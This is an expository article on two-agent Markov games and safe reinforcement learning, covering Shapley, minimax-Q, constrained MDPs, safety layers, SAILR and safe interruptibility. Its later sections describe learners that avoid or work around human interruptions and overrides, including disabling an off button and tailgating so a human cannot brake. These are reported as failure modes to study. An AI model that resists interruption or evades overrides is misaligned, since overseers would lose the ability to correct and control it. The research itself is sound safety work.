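# Two-agent Markov games with separate task and safety objectives

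## Markov games: self-interested agents in one shared environment (1953–1994)

A Markov game, or stochastic game, is a mathematical model of several agents acting in one environment. Each agent has its own actions and its own reward, and the agents' combined actions, together with chance, determine the environment's next state. In safe reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward while trying to limit the harm they do, some researchers use a two-agent Markov game in which one agent earns reward for a task and the other, which can override it, earns reward for safety. Shapley defined the model long before this use, in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and solved the case of two agents with opposite interests. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement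 learning*, applied it to agents that have to learn how to act.

### One agent: the Markov decision process

With a single agent, a Markov game is a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has five parts:

- a set of states S
- a set of actions A
- a transition kernel P(s′ | s, a), the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s
- a reward function R(s, a)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward t steps ahead count γᵗ times its face value.

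"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Littman mentions that the discount factor γ can also be read as the probability that the process continues after the current step.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state is the expected return from there, that is, the expected sum of discounted rewards. For the best possible policy, the value V and the value Q of taking a particular action first satisfy

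Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),  V(s) = max Q(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over actions a.

For example, a shop might earn 10 on a day when its street starts clean and 4 when it starts dirty. Sweeping costs 3 and makes the street clean the next morning; otherwise, it is dirty. With a discount factor γ of 0.9 and a clean street at the start, a shopkeeper who sweeps every day nets 7 a day, for a discounted total of 7/(1 − 0.9) = 70. One who never sweeps earns 10 on the first day and 4 on every later day, for a discounted total of 46. Sweeping lowers that day's earnings but raises the total because the street is clean the next morning.

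A finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 always has an optimal policy that is both stationary (the same rule at every step) and deterministic (one action per state). Neyman proves this in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* by treating the equations above as a procedure, which computer scientists call value iteration. Substituting any guess for V into the right-hand side gives a new guess. Each step shrinks the distance between any two guesses to at most γ times its previous value, so repeating it makes every starting guess converge to the same V. The best action in each state then follows from Q.

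Value iteration requires P and R. Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, works from experience alone. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in s′, the learner moves its estimate a little way, set by a learning rate α, towards what just happened:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ].

The estimates converge to the true values if the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often and lowers α slowly enough. The maximum in the formula makes Q-learning an *off-policy* method, meaning it estimates the value of acting optimally from the next step on, whatever the learner actually does. It can therefore use data from actions that its own best policy would never choose. An *on-policy* method such as Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of the next action the learner actually takes, so it estimates the value of the policy that produces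 the data. Suppose the shopkeeper experiments by leaving the broom in the cupboard one day in five. Q-learning values sweeping on a clean day at 70 because its estimate excludes future lapses. Sarsa's estimate includes them and comes to about 65.7.

### Two agents, two reward functions

Now a second shop opens next door. Neighbouring shops are the stock example in the textbook chapter *Multiagent Systems*: both gain from an inviting street, and they compete for customers. A two-agent Markov game describes them with the tuple

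(S, A₁, A₂, P, R₁, R₂, γ).

There is one set of states and one kernel P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), but each agent i has its own action set Aᵢ and its own reward function Rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂). At each step both agents observe the state s and choose actions simultaneously. Each then collects its own reward, and the environment draws the next state from P. If the agents follow policies π₁ and π₂, agent i's expected return from state s is

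Vᵢ(s) = E[ Rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) + γ Vᵢ(s′) ].

The other agent's action enters this formula twice, through the immediate reward Rᵢ and through the next state s′. If shop 2 cuts its prices this morning, shop 1 loses customers this morning, which lowers its immediate reward. If shop 2 drops litter, the next state changes, and shop 1 opens on a dirty street tomorrow. One agent can greatly affect another through the state even when neither reward function depends on the other agent's action. Although agents in a Markov game choose simultaneously, the definition also covers turn-taking games such as chess, where only one agent has a real choice in any given state.

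Here, "self-interested" means that agent 1 chooses π₁ to maximize V₁, agent 2 chooses π₂ to maximize V₂, and neither gives any weight to the other's return beyond what its own reward function contains. The agents need not be hostile, because agent 1 benefits from agent 2's losses only if R₁ rewards them, and R₁ could instead reward agent 2's success. Even two agents with the same reward function are self-interested in this sense.

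### Opposite, shared and mixed rewards

How the agents behave towards each other therefore depends on how R₁ and R₂ relate. Zhang, in *A Gentle Introduction to MARL*, defines two extremes: a two-agent zero-sum game, where R₁ + R₂ = 0 everywhere, and a game of identical interests, where R₁ = R₂ everywhere. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) similarly groups learning algorithms into cooperative, competitive and mixed. A game with one state and one step can show both extremes.

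Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum. The entries are agent 1's reward, and agent 2 receives the same number with the sign reversed.

| | Agent 2: rock | Agent 2: paper | Agent 2: scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **Agent 1: paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **Agent 1: scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road have a shared reward. Each entry goes to both.

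| | Driver 2: keep left | Driver 2: keep right |
|---|---|---|
| **Driver 1: keep left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Driver 1: keep right** | 0 | 1 |

There is no conflict between the drivers, yet they can still crash, because neither knows which side the other will pick.

All other games are general-sum, meaning the rewards need not be equal or opposite. The two shops play such a game. In this example, each shop earns what the single shop earned, and one sweeper is enough to keep the street clean. The table gives the shops' long-run returns from a clean start, with shop 1's listed first, when each shop either always sweeps or never does.

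| | Shop 2 always sweeps | Shop 2 never sweeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Shop 1 always sweeps** | 70, 70 | 70, 100 |
| **Shop 1 never sweeps** | 100, 70 | 46, 46 |

Both shops lose heavily if nobody sweeps, and each would rather the other did it. The sum of their returns ranges from 92 to 170, so they can gain jointly even though their interests partly conflict.

The conflict gets worse if sweeping costs 6 instead of 3. A shop that sweeps then loses 6 today for a gain of 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 tomorrow, so neither shop sweeps, although each sweep would bring the two shops a total gain of 10.8. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) deals with cases like this, where individual incentives run against the interest of the group. Its remedy is reward exchange, in which the agents agree to give each other a fixed proportion of their rewards. If each shop keeps a share k of its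 own reward and receives a share 1 − k of its neighbour's, sweeping when the neighbour does not is worth k(5.4 − 6) + (1 − k)5.4 = 5.4 − 6k, which is positive when k is below 0.9. Exchanging slightly more than a tenth of their rewards is therefore enough to make the shops sweep, because it changes their reward functions while leaving them as self-interested as before.

### Best response, Nash equilibrium and commitment

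What should agent 1 do? That depends on agent 2, so start by holding agent 2 to a fixed stationary policy π₂. Agent 1 can then average over agent 2's choices:

R̄₁(s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) R₁(s, a₁, a₂)

P̄(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂),

with both sums running over a₂. Agent 2 has disappeared from the notation. What remains is a set of states, a set of actions, a kernel, a reward function and a discount factor, in other words an MDP, and Neyman states the equivalence in general. An optimal policy in that MDP is a *best response* to π₂. All the single-agent results carry over with it: a best response exists, at least one is deterministic, and Q-learning can find it.

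In the street game with sweeping at its original cost of 3, suppose shop 2 sweeps each day with probability q. Tomorrow is certain to be clean if shop 1 sweeps, and clean with probability q if it does not. Sweeping is therefore worth 0.9 × 6 × (1 − q) to shop 1, which exceeds the cost of 3 when q is below 4/9. Shop 1's best response is to sweep when q is below 4/9 and not to sweep when q is above it. At exactly 4/9, both choices are equally good.

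All of this requires π₂ to stay fixed. If agent 2 is also learning, R̄₁ and P̄ change while agent 1 is estimating them, and the convergence proof for Q-learning no longer applies. Littman objected to applying MDP methods to several agents because the theory assumes an environment with no other adaptive agent.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies that are best responses to each other, so neither agent can gain by changing its policy alone. Rock-paper-scissors has one, in which both agents play each move with probability 1/3. The street game has three if we consider only policies that ignore the state: shop 1 always sweeps and shop 2 never does, the reverse, or each sweeps with probability 4/9. In the randomised equilibrium, both earn 70 from a clean start, and on some days both sweep while on others nobody does. The definition doesn't determine which equilibrium the shops will reach,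 or whether they will reach one at all. Fink later proved that general-sum games with finitely many agents, states and actions have stationary equilibria, but computing one is a separate problem. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* takes Fink's result as its starting point.

In a *Stackelberg* game, one agent, the leader, announces and commits to a policy first. The other agent, the follower, plays a best response, and the leader chooses its policy with that response in mind. If shop 1 can commit to never sweeping, shop 2's best response is to sweep every day, and shop 1 collects 100. *Policy Iteration for Two-Player General-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Kudo and Akimoto, 2024) gives the example of a shopping site whose owner sets the page layout, advertisements and bonuses while anticipating how a user will react. Once the owner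 has fixed the design, the user faces an ordinary MDP.

The leader's problem is harder than the follower's, and it may have no single best answer. In a two-state game that Kudo and Akimoto work through, the leader earns 1 on each step that the follower stays in its current state, and the follower earns a bonus for moving to the other state. The leader can keep the follower in state 1 by committing to an action in state 2 that lowers the follower's reward by more than the bonus. It can also keep the follower in state 2 by committing to an action that lowers the follower's reward in state 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, either commitment is worth 10 to the leader from the state where the follower stays and 9 from the other. A stationary Stackelberg equilibrium requires one policy that is best from every state, so this game has no such equilibrium because the leader's best commitment depends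 on the starting state.

### What Shapley proved

When the rewards are exactly opposite, much of this trouble goes away. Von Neumann had shown that every finite zero-sum table has a *value*, an average payoff that one agent can guarantee itself and the other can stop it from exceeding, provided both may randomise. The value of rock-paper-scissors, for example, is 0. An agent that may randomise does no worse by committing to its strategy first. Shapley extended this result from single tables to games that move from state to state.

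Shapley's game has finitely many states and actions, and after every step there is a positive probability that play stops. If the smallest such probability is ε and the largest absolute reward is M, the expected total winnings are at most M/ε. Kalogiannis's (2021) lecture notes, *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, present the proof in modern terms, and it is much like the one for MDPs.

1. Guess a value V(s′) for every state. For each state s, write down a table whose entry for the actions a₁, a₂ is the reward now plus the expected guess for the next state.
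2. Replace the guess for s by the value of that table. An MDP takes a maximum at this point; here two agents pull in opposite directions, so the value of a zero-sum game takes its place.
3. If no entry of a table changes by more than some amount d, its value changes by no more than d either. Two different guesses enter the tables multiplied by the probability that play continues, at most 1 − ε. Each round of replacement therefore shrinks the gap between them by at least that factor.
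4. The rounds converge to one set of values, from any starting guess.
5. If an agent plays its optimal mix for the table of whatever state it is in, it secures those values. The part of the game after step t can upset the result by at most a multiple of (1 − ε)ᵗ, which dwindles to nothing.

So every such game has a unique value in each state, and both agents have optimal stationary policies. A discount factor γ is equivalent to a constant stopping probability of 1 − γ, and *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (Renault, 2019) states the theorem using a discount factor.

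One of Renault's examples is small enough to solve by hand. Imagine a runner who has to cross a yard while a guard holds a single snowball. Each turn the runner hides or runs, and the guard waits or throws. If the runner runs while the guard waits, or hides while the guard throws, the runner wins 1. Running into a throw wins 0. If the runner hides and the guard waits, nothing happens and they play again. With γ = 0.9, "play again" is worth 0.9v, where v is the unknown value of the game, and the table is

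| | Guard waits | Guard throws |
|---|---|---|
| **Runner hides** | 0.9v | 1 |
| **Runner runs** | 1 | 0 |

The runner should hide with the probability that makes both columns equally good. This gives v = 1/(2 − 0.9v), so v and the probability of hiding are both about 0.76. Neither deterministic policy works, because a runner who always hides waits forever and one who always runs gets hit. In an MDP, by contrast, randomising never beats the best deterministic policy.

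MDPs, formulated in 1957, were a restriction of Shapley's earlier model, for which value iteration was already known to converge. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman admits that he had this history backwards in 1994, when he thought of Markov games as a generalisation of MDPs.

### What Littman added

Shapley's procedure needs the kernel and the rewards. Littman combined it with Q-learning to do without them. The resulting algorithm, minimax-Q, keeps an estimate Q(s, a, o) for each action a of the agent and each action o of the opponent, and updates it from experience as Q-learning does. The difference lies in the value of the next state. Where Q-learning takes the largest Q, minimax-Q computes

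V(s) = max over π of [ min over o of Σ π(a) Q(s, a, o) ],

the best average reward that a randomised choice π can guarantee against the opponent's most damaging reply. That calculation is a linear program, which the algorithm solves after every step, at some expense in computing time.

The test was a simplified game of soccer on a grid of four squares by five. Each of two players moves one square in any of four directions or stands still, and the two moves take effect in random order. A player who tries to enter the opponent's square loses the ball to the opponent. A player scores a point by carrying the ball into the goal. A defender who stands in the right place can block any predictable attacker indefinitely, so an attacker must randomise to get past.

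Littman trained four policies for a million steps each, two with minimax-Q and two with plain Q-learning. For each algorithm, one learner trained against a random opponent and the other against a copy of itself. He then froze the policies and tested each against three opponents: a random player, a hand-built player with simple rules for scoring and blocking, and a "challenger", a new Q-learner trained to beat the frozen policy. The table shows the percentage of games each policy won.

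| Test opponent | Minimax-Q, random practice | Minimax-Q, self-play | Q-learning, random practice | Q-learning, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Hand-built | 48.1 | 53.7 | 26.1 | 76.3 |
| Challenger | 35.0 | 37.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The self-taught Q-learner has the best results of the four on the first two rows, but its 76.3% was luck. Inspection showed that it had learned a defence that happened to be perfect against the hand-built player's particular rules. Neither Q-learner won a game against an opponent that could study it, because Q-learning looks for deterministic policies and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies did far better, but 37.5% is still well short of breaking even, which a truly optimal policy would have done against any challenger. Littman's explanation is that a million steps were too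 few for convergence. The evidence is also limited to one tiny game and one reported run per challenger.

Littman calls a minimax policy "safe" only in the sense that no opponent can push its expected reward below a known floor, not in the sense of avoiding harm. The retrospective adds some reservations about the experiment. An agent that keeps learning may not need to randomise, since it can adjust once an opponent starts to exploit it. An unhelpful training opponent may also keep the learner away from much of the state space. Littman and Csaba Szepesvári later proved that minimax-Q converges.

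The larger gap was the general-sum case, which the 1994 paper set aside. When rewards are opposite, an agent loses nothing by preparing for the worst case, because the opponent's best response is the worst case. With other rewards, minimax can be too pessimistic. Shop 1 would plan for a neighbour who never sweeps, even if that neighbour had every reason to sweep. Poupart (2026) still teaches the two cases with separate algorithms, minimax-Q for zero-sum games and Nash-Q for general-sum games. Nash-Q uses an equilibrium of the current table where minimax-Q uses the minimax value. Littman had expected to have something to say about general-sum games by the next conference deadline, but several papers later he doubted whether they can be "meaningfully solved" at all.

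## Safety handled for a single learner: constraints and overrides (1990s–2021)

Before researchers assigned safety to a second agent, they had two ways of keeping a single learner safe. One added a limit on harm to the learner's optimisation problem. The other placed a mechanism between the learner and the environment to replace dangerous actions before they took effect.

### A budget for harm

A constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) adds two things to an ordinary MDP: a safety cost L(s, a), which the environment charges for an unsafe state or action, and a budget d. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. One agent looks for the policy π that solves

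maximise V(π) subject to V_L(π) ≤ d,

where V(π) is the expected discounted reward from the start and V_L(π) is the expected discounted safety cost. Reward and cost stay separate, so nobody has to decide in advance how many deliveries are worth one collision.

Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, convert the budget d for a discounted sum of costs into a per-step allowance, d(1 − γ), which is easier to picture. With a discount factor of 0.99, a budget of 1 allows an average cost of 0.01 per step. The limit applies only to the average, so a policy that is harmless in most runs and disastrous in a few can still meet it.

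*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) defines the cost L so that the budget d is a probability. L is 1 at the moment the learner enters an unsafe region, which it cannot leave, and 0 at all other times. V_L(π) is then the probability of failure, averaged over horizons of different lengths, and d is the failure probability the designer tolerates.

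The usual way to solve a constrained MDP is the Lagrangian method, which turns the budget into a price. It introduces a number λ, the multiplier, and solves

min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of [ V(π) − λ (V_L(π) − d) ].

For any fixed λ, the term λd is a constant, so the learner faces an ordinary MDP with the reward R − λL. After a round of learning, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the budget and adjusts the price:

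λ ← max(0, λ + β (V_L(π) − d)),

where β is a step size. Harm becomes dearer while the policy is over budget and cheaper while it is under. In practice, as Yu and colleagues describe, most implementations adjust the policy and λ at the same time, each by small gradient steps.

Suppose a courier chooses between two roads each day. The fast road earns 10 and has a safety cost of 1, while the slow road earns 6 and has no safety cost. The safety cost may average at most 0.25 a day. The best policy takes the fast road with probability 1/4 and earns 7 a day on average. Always taking the fast road exceeds the budget, and always taking the slow road earns only 6, so a constrained MDP can require a randomised policy, which an ordinary MDP never does. The correct penalty per unit of safety cost is λ = 4, because the fast road then nets 10 − 4 = 6, the same as the slow road.

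Suppose the search for that price starts at λ = 0, with β = 1 and a courier who always takes the road that pays more after the price is deducted. The courier takes the fast road for six days while λ rises by 0.75 a day to 4.5. Two slow days follow, and λ falls by 0.25 a day to 4, where the roads tie. If the courier breaks ties in favour of the fast road, one fast day and three slow ones then repeat in a cycle. The average over a cycle meets the budget exactly, but the courier never follows the best policy on any single day, and the first six days have a total cost of 6 against an allowance of 1.5.

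### Why the multiplier is not an agent

The min-max expression has the form of a zero-sum game, and papers often describe it as having two players, one choosing π to maximize the bracket and the other choosing λ to minimize it. In a two-agent Markov game, however, the second agent's actions help determine the next state, while the kernel in a constrained MDP is still P(s′ | s, a). The multiplier takes no action in the environment, and its value is the same in every state.

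λ also acts too late to stop the courier from driving onto a collapsed bridge. It can only increase the penalty for the next such trip, after the algorithm has measured the harm from this one. DESTA, a 2021 method by Mguni and colleagues, instead assigns safety to an agent that can act in the state where the danger arises.

### Violations during training, and some repairs

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) report that Lagrangian methods oscillate and overshoot, causing the learner to violate its constraints during training. They attribute this to the standard update, which makes the multiplier λ a running sum of past excesses over the constraint limit. Control engineers call this integral control. The sum builds up slowly, and it continues to penalize the learner after the violation has ended.

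Their fix adds the other two terms of a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. The proportional term raises the penalty as soon as cost exceeds the limit, and the derivative term responds to how fast the cost is changing. The method set a new best result on Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, and was less sensitive to its parameter settings. The controller still reacts only to measured cost, so a learner that starts with no knowledge must do some harm before the penalty changes.

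Wagener and colleagues argue that Lagrangian methods may end with a safe policy but guarantee nothing about the policies used along the way. Searching for a point that is a maximum in the policy π and a minimum in the multiplier λ is also numerically unstable when a neural network represents the policy, which makes these methods less reliable than ordinary reinforcement learning. Some algorithms, such as constrained policy optimization (CPO, 2017), enforce the constraint at every update. This requires solving a constrained problem each time, which takes a lot of computation, and the constraint still holds only in expectation.

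### The safety layer: correcting one action at a time

Some safety limits must hold at every moment. In *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) considered systems such as data-centre cooling, where temperatures and pressures must stay below fixed thresholds from the day a learner takes control. They added a "safety layer" on top of the learner's policy. The learner chooses a *proposed action*, the layer corrects it if necessary, and the environment receives the result, called the *executed action*.

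1. The policy network proposes an action μ(s), for example a set of motor forces.
2. A model predicts the quantity of interest, such as a temperature, one step later: c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a. A small neural network supplies g(s), which measures how strongly each component of the action moves that quantity.
3. If the prediction is within the limit C, the proposed action goes through. If not, the layer executes the nearest action whose predicted result is exactly at the limit.

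The model is linear in the action, so step 3 has an exact solution as long as only one limit binds at a time:

a* = μ(s) − λ* g(s), where λ* = max(0, [c(s) + g(s)·μ(s) − C] / [g(s)·g(s)]).

For example, suppose a ball at position 0.85 must stay below 0.9, its proposed velocity is 1, and g = 0.1. The predicted position is 0.95, which is 0.05 too far. The formula gives λ* = 0.05/0.01 = 5 and an executed velocity of 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, which takes the ball to 0.9. λ* is again a Lagrange multiplier, but the layer computes a new one in every state and applies it before the action happens.

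Dalal and colleagues trained the model beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Accurate prediction mattered less than they expected. When they held one random action fixed throughout each episode, the model's predictions improved but the safety layer got worse, apparently because the data was less varied.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, a ball follows a moving target inside an interval or a cube. In the others, a spaceship has to reach a target between two walls or inside a diamond-shaped arena. They ran DDPG, a standard learning algorithm for continuous actions, with the safety layer, on its own, and with a penalty for approaching the boundary. For the penalty, they tried six margins and kept the best. With the safety layer, no run violated a constraint on any task across 10 random seeds. Without it, many episodes ended in a violation. The layer also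 sped up learning, and on the spaceship tasks it was the only version that converged. A collision ended the episode, so a spaceship that kept hitting walls seldom found the target. The penalty made results worse on those tasks.

The zero-violation result covers the reinforcement learning but not the data collection before it, when an episode of random actions ended if it crossed a limit. The result also depends on a safety margin, because the layer predicts only one step ahead and a moving object cannot stop at once. The layer started correcting the ball at 0.1 from the boundary of a box of width 1, and the spaceship at 0.05 from the wall. Dalal and colleagues say that zero violations may be unattainable in an arbitrary MDP, where an action can have consequences much later, and they restrict their claim to physical systems in which correcting one or a few actions is enough.

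Later papers address these limits. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe-driving methods, classifies the safety layer as a method for instantaneous constraints. The toolkit keeps training the linear model alongside the policy, because an improving policy visits different states from those in the original data. Yu and colleagues object to the short horizon. If no action can prevent a violation from a given state, the correction has to come long before the agent reaches it, so they train their correcting policy on expected future cost instead of immediate cost.

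### SAILR: stopping the learner and making it pay

SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning policies with Reinforcement), the method of Wagener and colleagues, also looks beyond the next step. It needs a backup policy μ that is likely to stay safe from the starting state, such as braking to a halt. The backup does not have to earn any reward. Let Q̄(s, a) be the estimated probability of eventual failure if the learner takes action a now and the backup controls everything afterwards. Let Q̄(s, μ) be the same probability if the backup also chooses the present action. SAILR intervenes when

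Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, μ) > η,

that is, when the proposed action is more dangerous than the backup's choice by more than a threshold η. This difference is the action's *advantage*, here in terms of cost, so a large advantage is bad.

SAILR uses a difference because a rule that blocked every action with a high Q̄ would pointlessly block all actions in a state where even braking fails nine times in ten. SAILR lets the learner continue in such a state.

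In the real environment, the backup takes over and steers to safety, but in the learner's data, the proposed action leads to a dead end, with a penalty and no further reward. The learner therefore faces an ordinary MDP without a constraint or multiplier, which any standard algorithm can solve. The learner is meant to avoid triggering the override so thoroughly that it remains safe when the designer switches the override off.

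Wagener and colleagues prove a guarantee for that final, unprotected policy. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let the penalty be −1, and suppose the learned policy π̂ comes within ε of the best return in the modified MDP. Then, for any comparison policy π*,

V(π*) − V(π̂) ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε,

V_L(π̂) ≤ Q̄(start, μ) + min(σ + η, 2γ)/(1 − γ) + ε.

P is the discounted probability that π* would trigger the override, and σ allows for errors in Q̄ that make the backup look safer than it is.

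1. With the override on, the probability of failure equals the backup's own probability plus the discounted sum of the advantages of the executed actions. Each advantage that gets past the test is at most η, so the sum is at most η/(1 − γ). If η is 0 and Q̄ is exact, the protected learner is no more dangerous than the backup.
2. A learner that does well in the modified MDP seldom triggers the override, because doing so costs it a penalty and all later reward. Removing the override therefore changes little.

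With γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If the best safe policy would trigger the override with probability 0.05, SAILR may lose up to 10 of that, plus ε. A threshold of η = 0.08 adds 0.08/0.01 = 8 to the safety bound, which then rules out nothing because it limits a probability, and a probability can't exceed 1. Several of the experiments used thresholds of this size, so the evidence for safety in those settings comes from the measurements.

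The proof also requires every state to offer at least one action that the override permits. Otherwise, the learner may earn more by triggering the override. Suppose a move earns 1 and leads to a state where the override blocks every action. With a penalty of −1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the move is worth 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, while staying away earns 0. The learner therefore makes the move, and its policy is unsafe once the override is removed. A larger penalty fixes this example but not the general case, because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes many steps after the reward. SAILR's advantage test meets the requirement when the backup uses only actions that the learner also has, since the action with the lowest Q̄ always passes.

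The experiments used two simulated robots.

| | Point robot | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Follow a circle of radius 5 at high speed | Run forward |
| Safety limit | Stay within 2.5 of the centre line | Keep one body part between heights 0.4 and 1 |
| Backup policy | Brake to a stop | Reset, or plan 16 steps ahead |
| Threshold η | 0.08 with a neural network, 0 with a physical model | 0.2 with the planner |
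| Penalty for an override | −2 | −0.1 |
| Tolerated failure probability | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Training epochs (batch size 4,000) | 500 | 1,250 |
| Random seeds | 10 | 8 |

Wagener and colleagues compared SAILR with CPO, a Lagrangian method, and a variant of the Lagrangian method that also filters actions using a learned estimate of danger. On the point robot, all three versions of SAILR had higher returns, were safer after training, and had fewer violations during training than the other methods. On the half-cheetah, SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training, and its final return was comparable to CPO's.

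In the half-cheetah experiments, the simplest override predicted the robot's height one step ahead and stopped the episode if the prediction was out of range. It prevented all violations during training, but the learned policy was consistently unsafe without it. Wagener and colleagues suspect that the robot could reach postures from which every action triggered the override, a case their proof excludes. The planner, which looked 16 steps ahead, produced policies that stayed safe on their own. The absence of violations during training with an override is therefore weak evidence that the learned policy is safe without one.

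SAILR also depends on a reasonably accurate model. When the point robot's model assumed half the true mass and the cost applied only to actual violations, violations accumulated during training and returns fell. A cost that rose gradually near the boundary compensated for much of the model's error.

More recent work combines the override with the cost budget of the constrained MDP. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) adds the cost the learner has already accumulated to a pessimistic estimate of the discounted future cost if a known cautious policy took over after the proposed action. The learner acts freely while this total is below the budget d, and the cautious policy takes control when the total reaches d. With a budget of 10 and an accumulated cost of 6, for example, the learner continues if the estimate is 3.5, but the cautious policy takes over if it is 4.2. Given a well-calibrated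 model of the environment and some further assumptions, the constraint holds with high probability in every training episode, a guarantee the Lagrangian method cannot offer.

### What a learner does once someone replaces its actions

SAILR is designed to make its learner react to the override, whereas *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) aims to prevent that reaction. Its example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Outdoor work then yields at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay inside, which nobody intended. In more serious cases, a learner might disable its off button to protect its reward.

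"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy rather than as an event in the environment. In state s, the agent follows an imposed policy with probability θI(s) and its own policy otherwise. I(s) indicates whether the state calls for an interruption, and θ is an upper limit on the probability of interruption that rises towards 1 over time. θ has to stay below 1 during learning because an agent that never carries out an action cannot learn its value. An agent is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still becomes optimal, in the long run, for a world with no further interruptions.

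Q-learning has this property, given enough exploration, because it is off-policy. Sarsa does not, because its update uses the next executed action, so interruptions affect its estimates.

Orseau and Armstrong use an example with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 to prove that Sarsa can learn to avoid interruptions. In state 1, the agent can stay put for a reward of 0.9, or earn 1 and move to state 2. In state 2, it can earn another 1, but an operator often forces an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, the route through state 2 is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If the operator steps in at least half the time, the route is worth at most 1.75, so Sarsa learns to stay in state 1, where the operator never intervenes. "Safe Sarsa" fixes this with one change to the update, drawing the next action from the agent's own policy even if the agent executed a different action.

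The result assumes that the reward function is correct and that the interruptions are incidental to the task. If the reward omits some harm and the override exists to prevent it, a safely interruptible learner keeps proposing the harmful action and always needs the override. A learner that adapts to the override may become safe without it, which is the aim of SAILR, or may find a way around it. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether policy-search methods, which adjust a policy directly without estimating values, can be safely interruptible.

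### Several learners

Interruptions are harder for a learner to ignore when they happen to another agent. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi et al., 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam's in front and Bob's behind. Both cars earn reward for speed and lose some for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes the wheel to brake, except when Bob's car is so close that braking might cause a crash. Bob's car learns to tailgate, because the small penalty for closeness is outweighed by the reward for going faster when Adam never brakes. Adam can still take control of his car, but the fear of a crash now keeps him from braking.

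The single-agent definition of safe interruptibility does not extend to several learners, because each agent's optimal policy depends on what the others do and the learners may never converge. Its replacement, *dynamic safe interruptibility*, requires every agent to keep exploring all states and actions despite the interruptions. It also requires that the way an agent's value estimates change after a given joint action not depend on how often interruptions occur.

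Agents that observe everyone's actions and learn a value for each combination, Q(s, a₁, a₂), meet both conditions if they use an update such as Q-learning's. *Independent learners*, which keep values only for their own actions, do not. In the road game, for example, driver 2 might prefer to keep left while an operator forces it to the right 90% of the time. An independent driver 1 then estimates that keeping left earns 0.1 and keeping right earns 0.9, so it learns to keep right. When the interruptions stop, the two crash. A driver 1 that observed both actions would learn, even during the interruptions, that keeping left earns 1 when driver 2 also keeps left. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a two-action game of this kind in their proof.

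Pruning restores the property. After any step in which an agent was interrupted, every agent receives a signal and discards its observation of that step. Driver 1 then learns only from the remaining 10% of steps, in which driver 2 keeps left, and correctly values keeping left at 1. Discarding data can mislead a learner, since one that dropped every step ending in a crash would conclude that crashes do not happen. Pruning is sound here because an interruption depends on the state before the action and not on what follows it.

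The published NIPS reviews of the paper are favourable but note its limits. The analysis covers learners that store a table of values, not neural networks, and excludes on-policy methods. The paper reports no experiments. One reviewer calls the pruning "overly strong", and another questions a step in the submitted proof of the lemma that supports the pruning. Assuming that the signal is available is also demanding, since cars from different makers may not tell each other when a human has taken the wheel.

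### Which algorithms adapt and which do not

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, described these cases with one model. A modified-action MDP is an MDP with an extra function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the environment receives action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can describe an override, a damaged motor or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting the agent act. They also worked out what four learning algorithms converge to.

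- **Q-learning** ends with the policy that would be best if nobody modified its actions.
- **Virtual Sarsa**, which draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, ends in the same place. It generalises Safe Sarsa.
- **Empirical Sarsa**, which uses the next executed action, takes account of later modifications but ignores the one it faces now. In some environments it has no stable solution.
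- **Evolution strategies**, which try out variations of a policy and keep those with a higher total reward, adapt fully, since they respond to whatever raises the reward.

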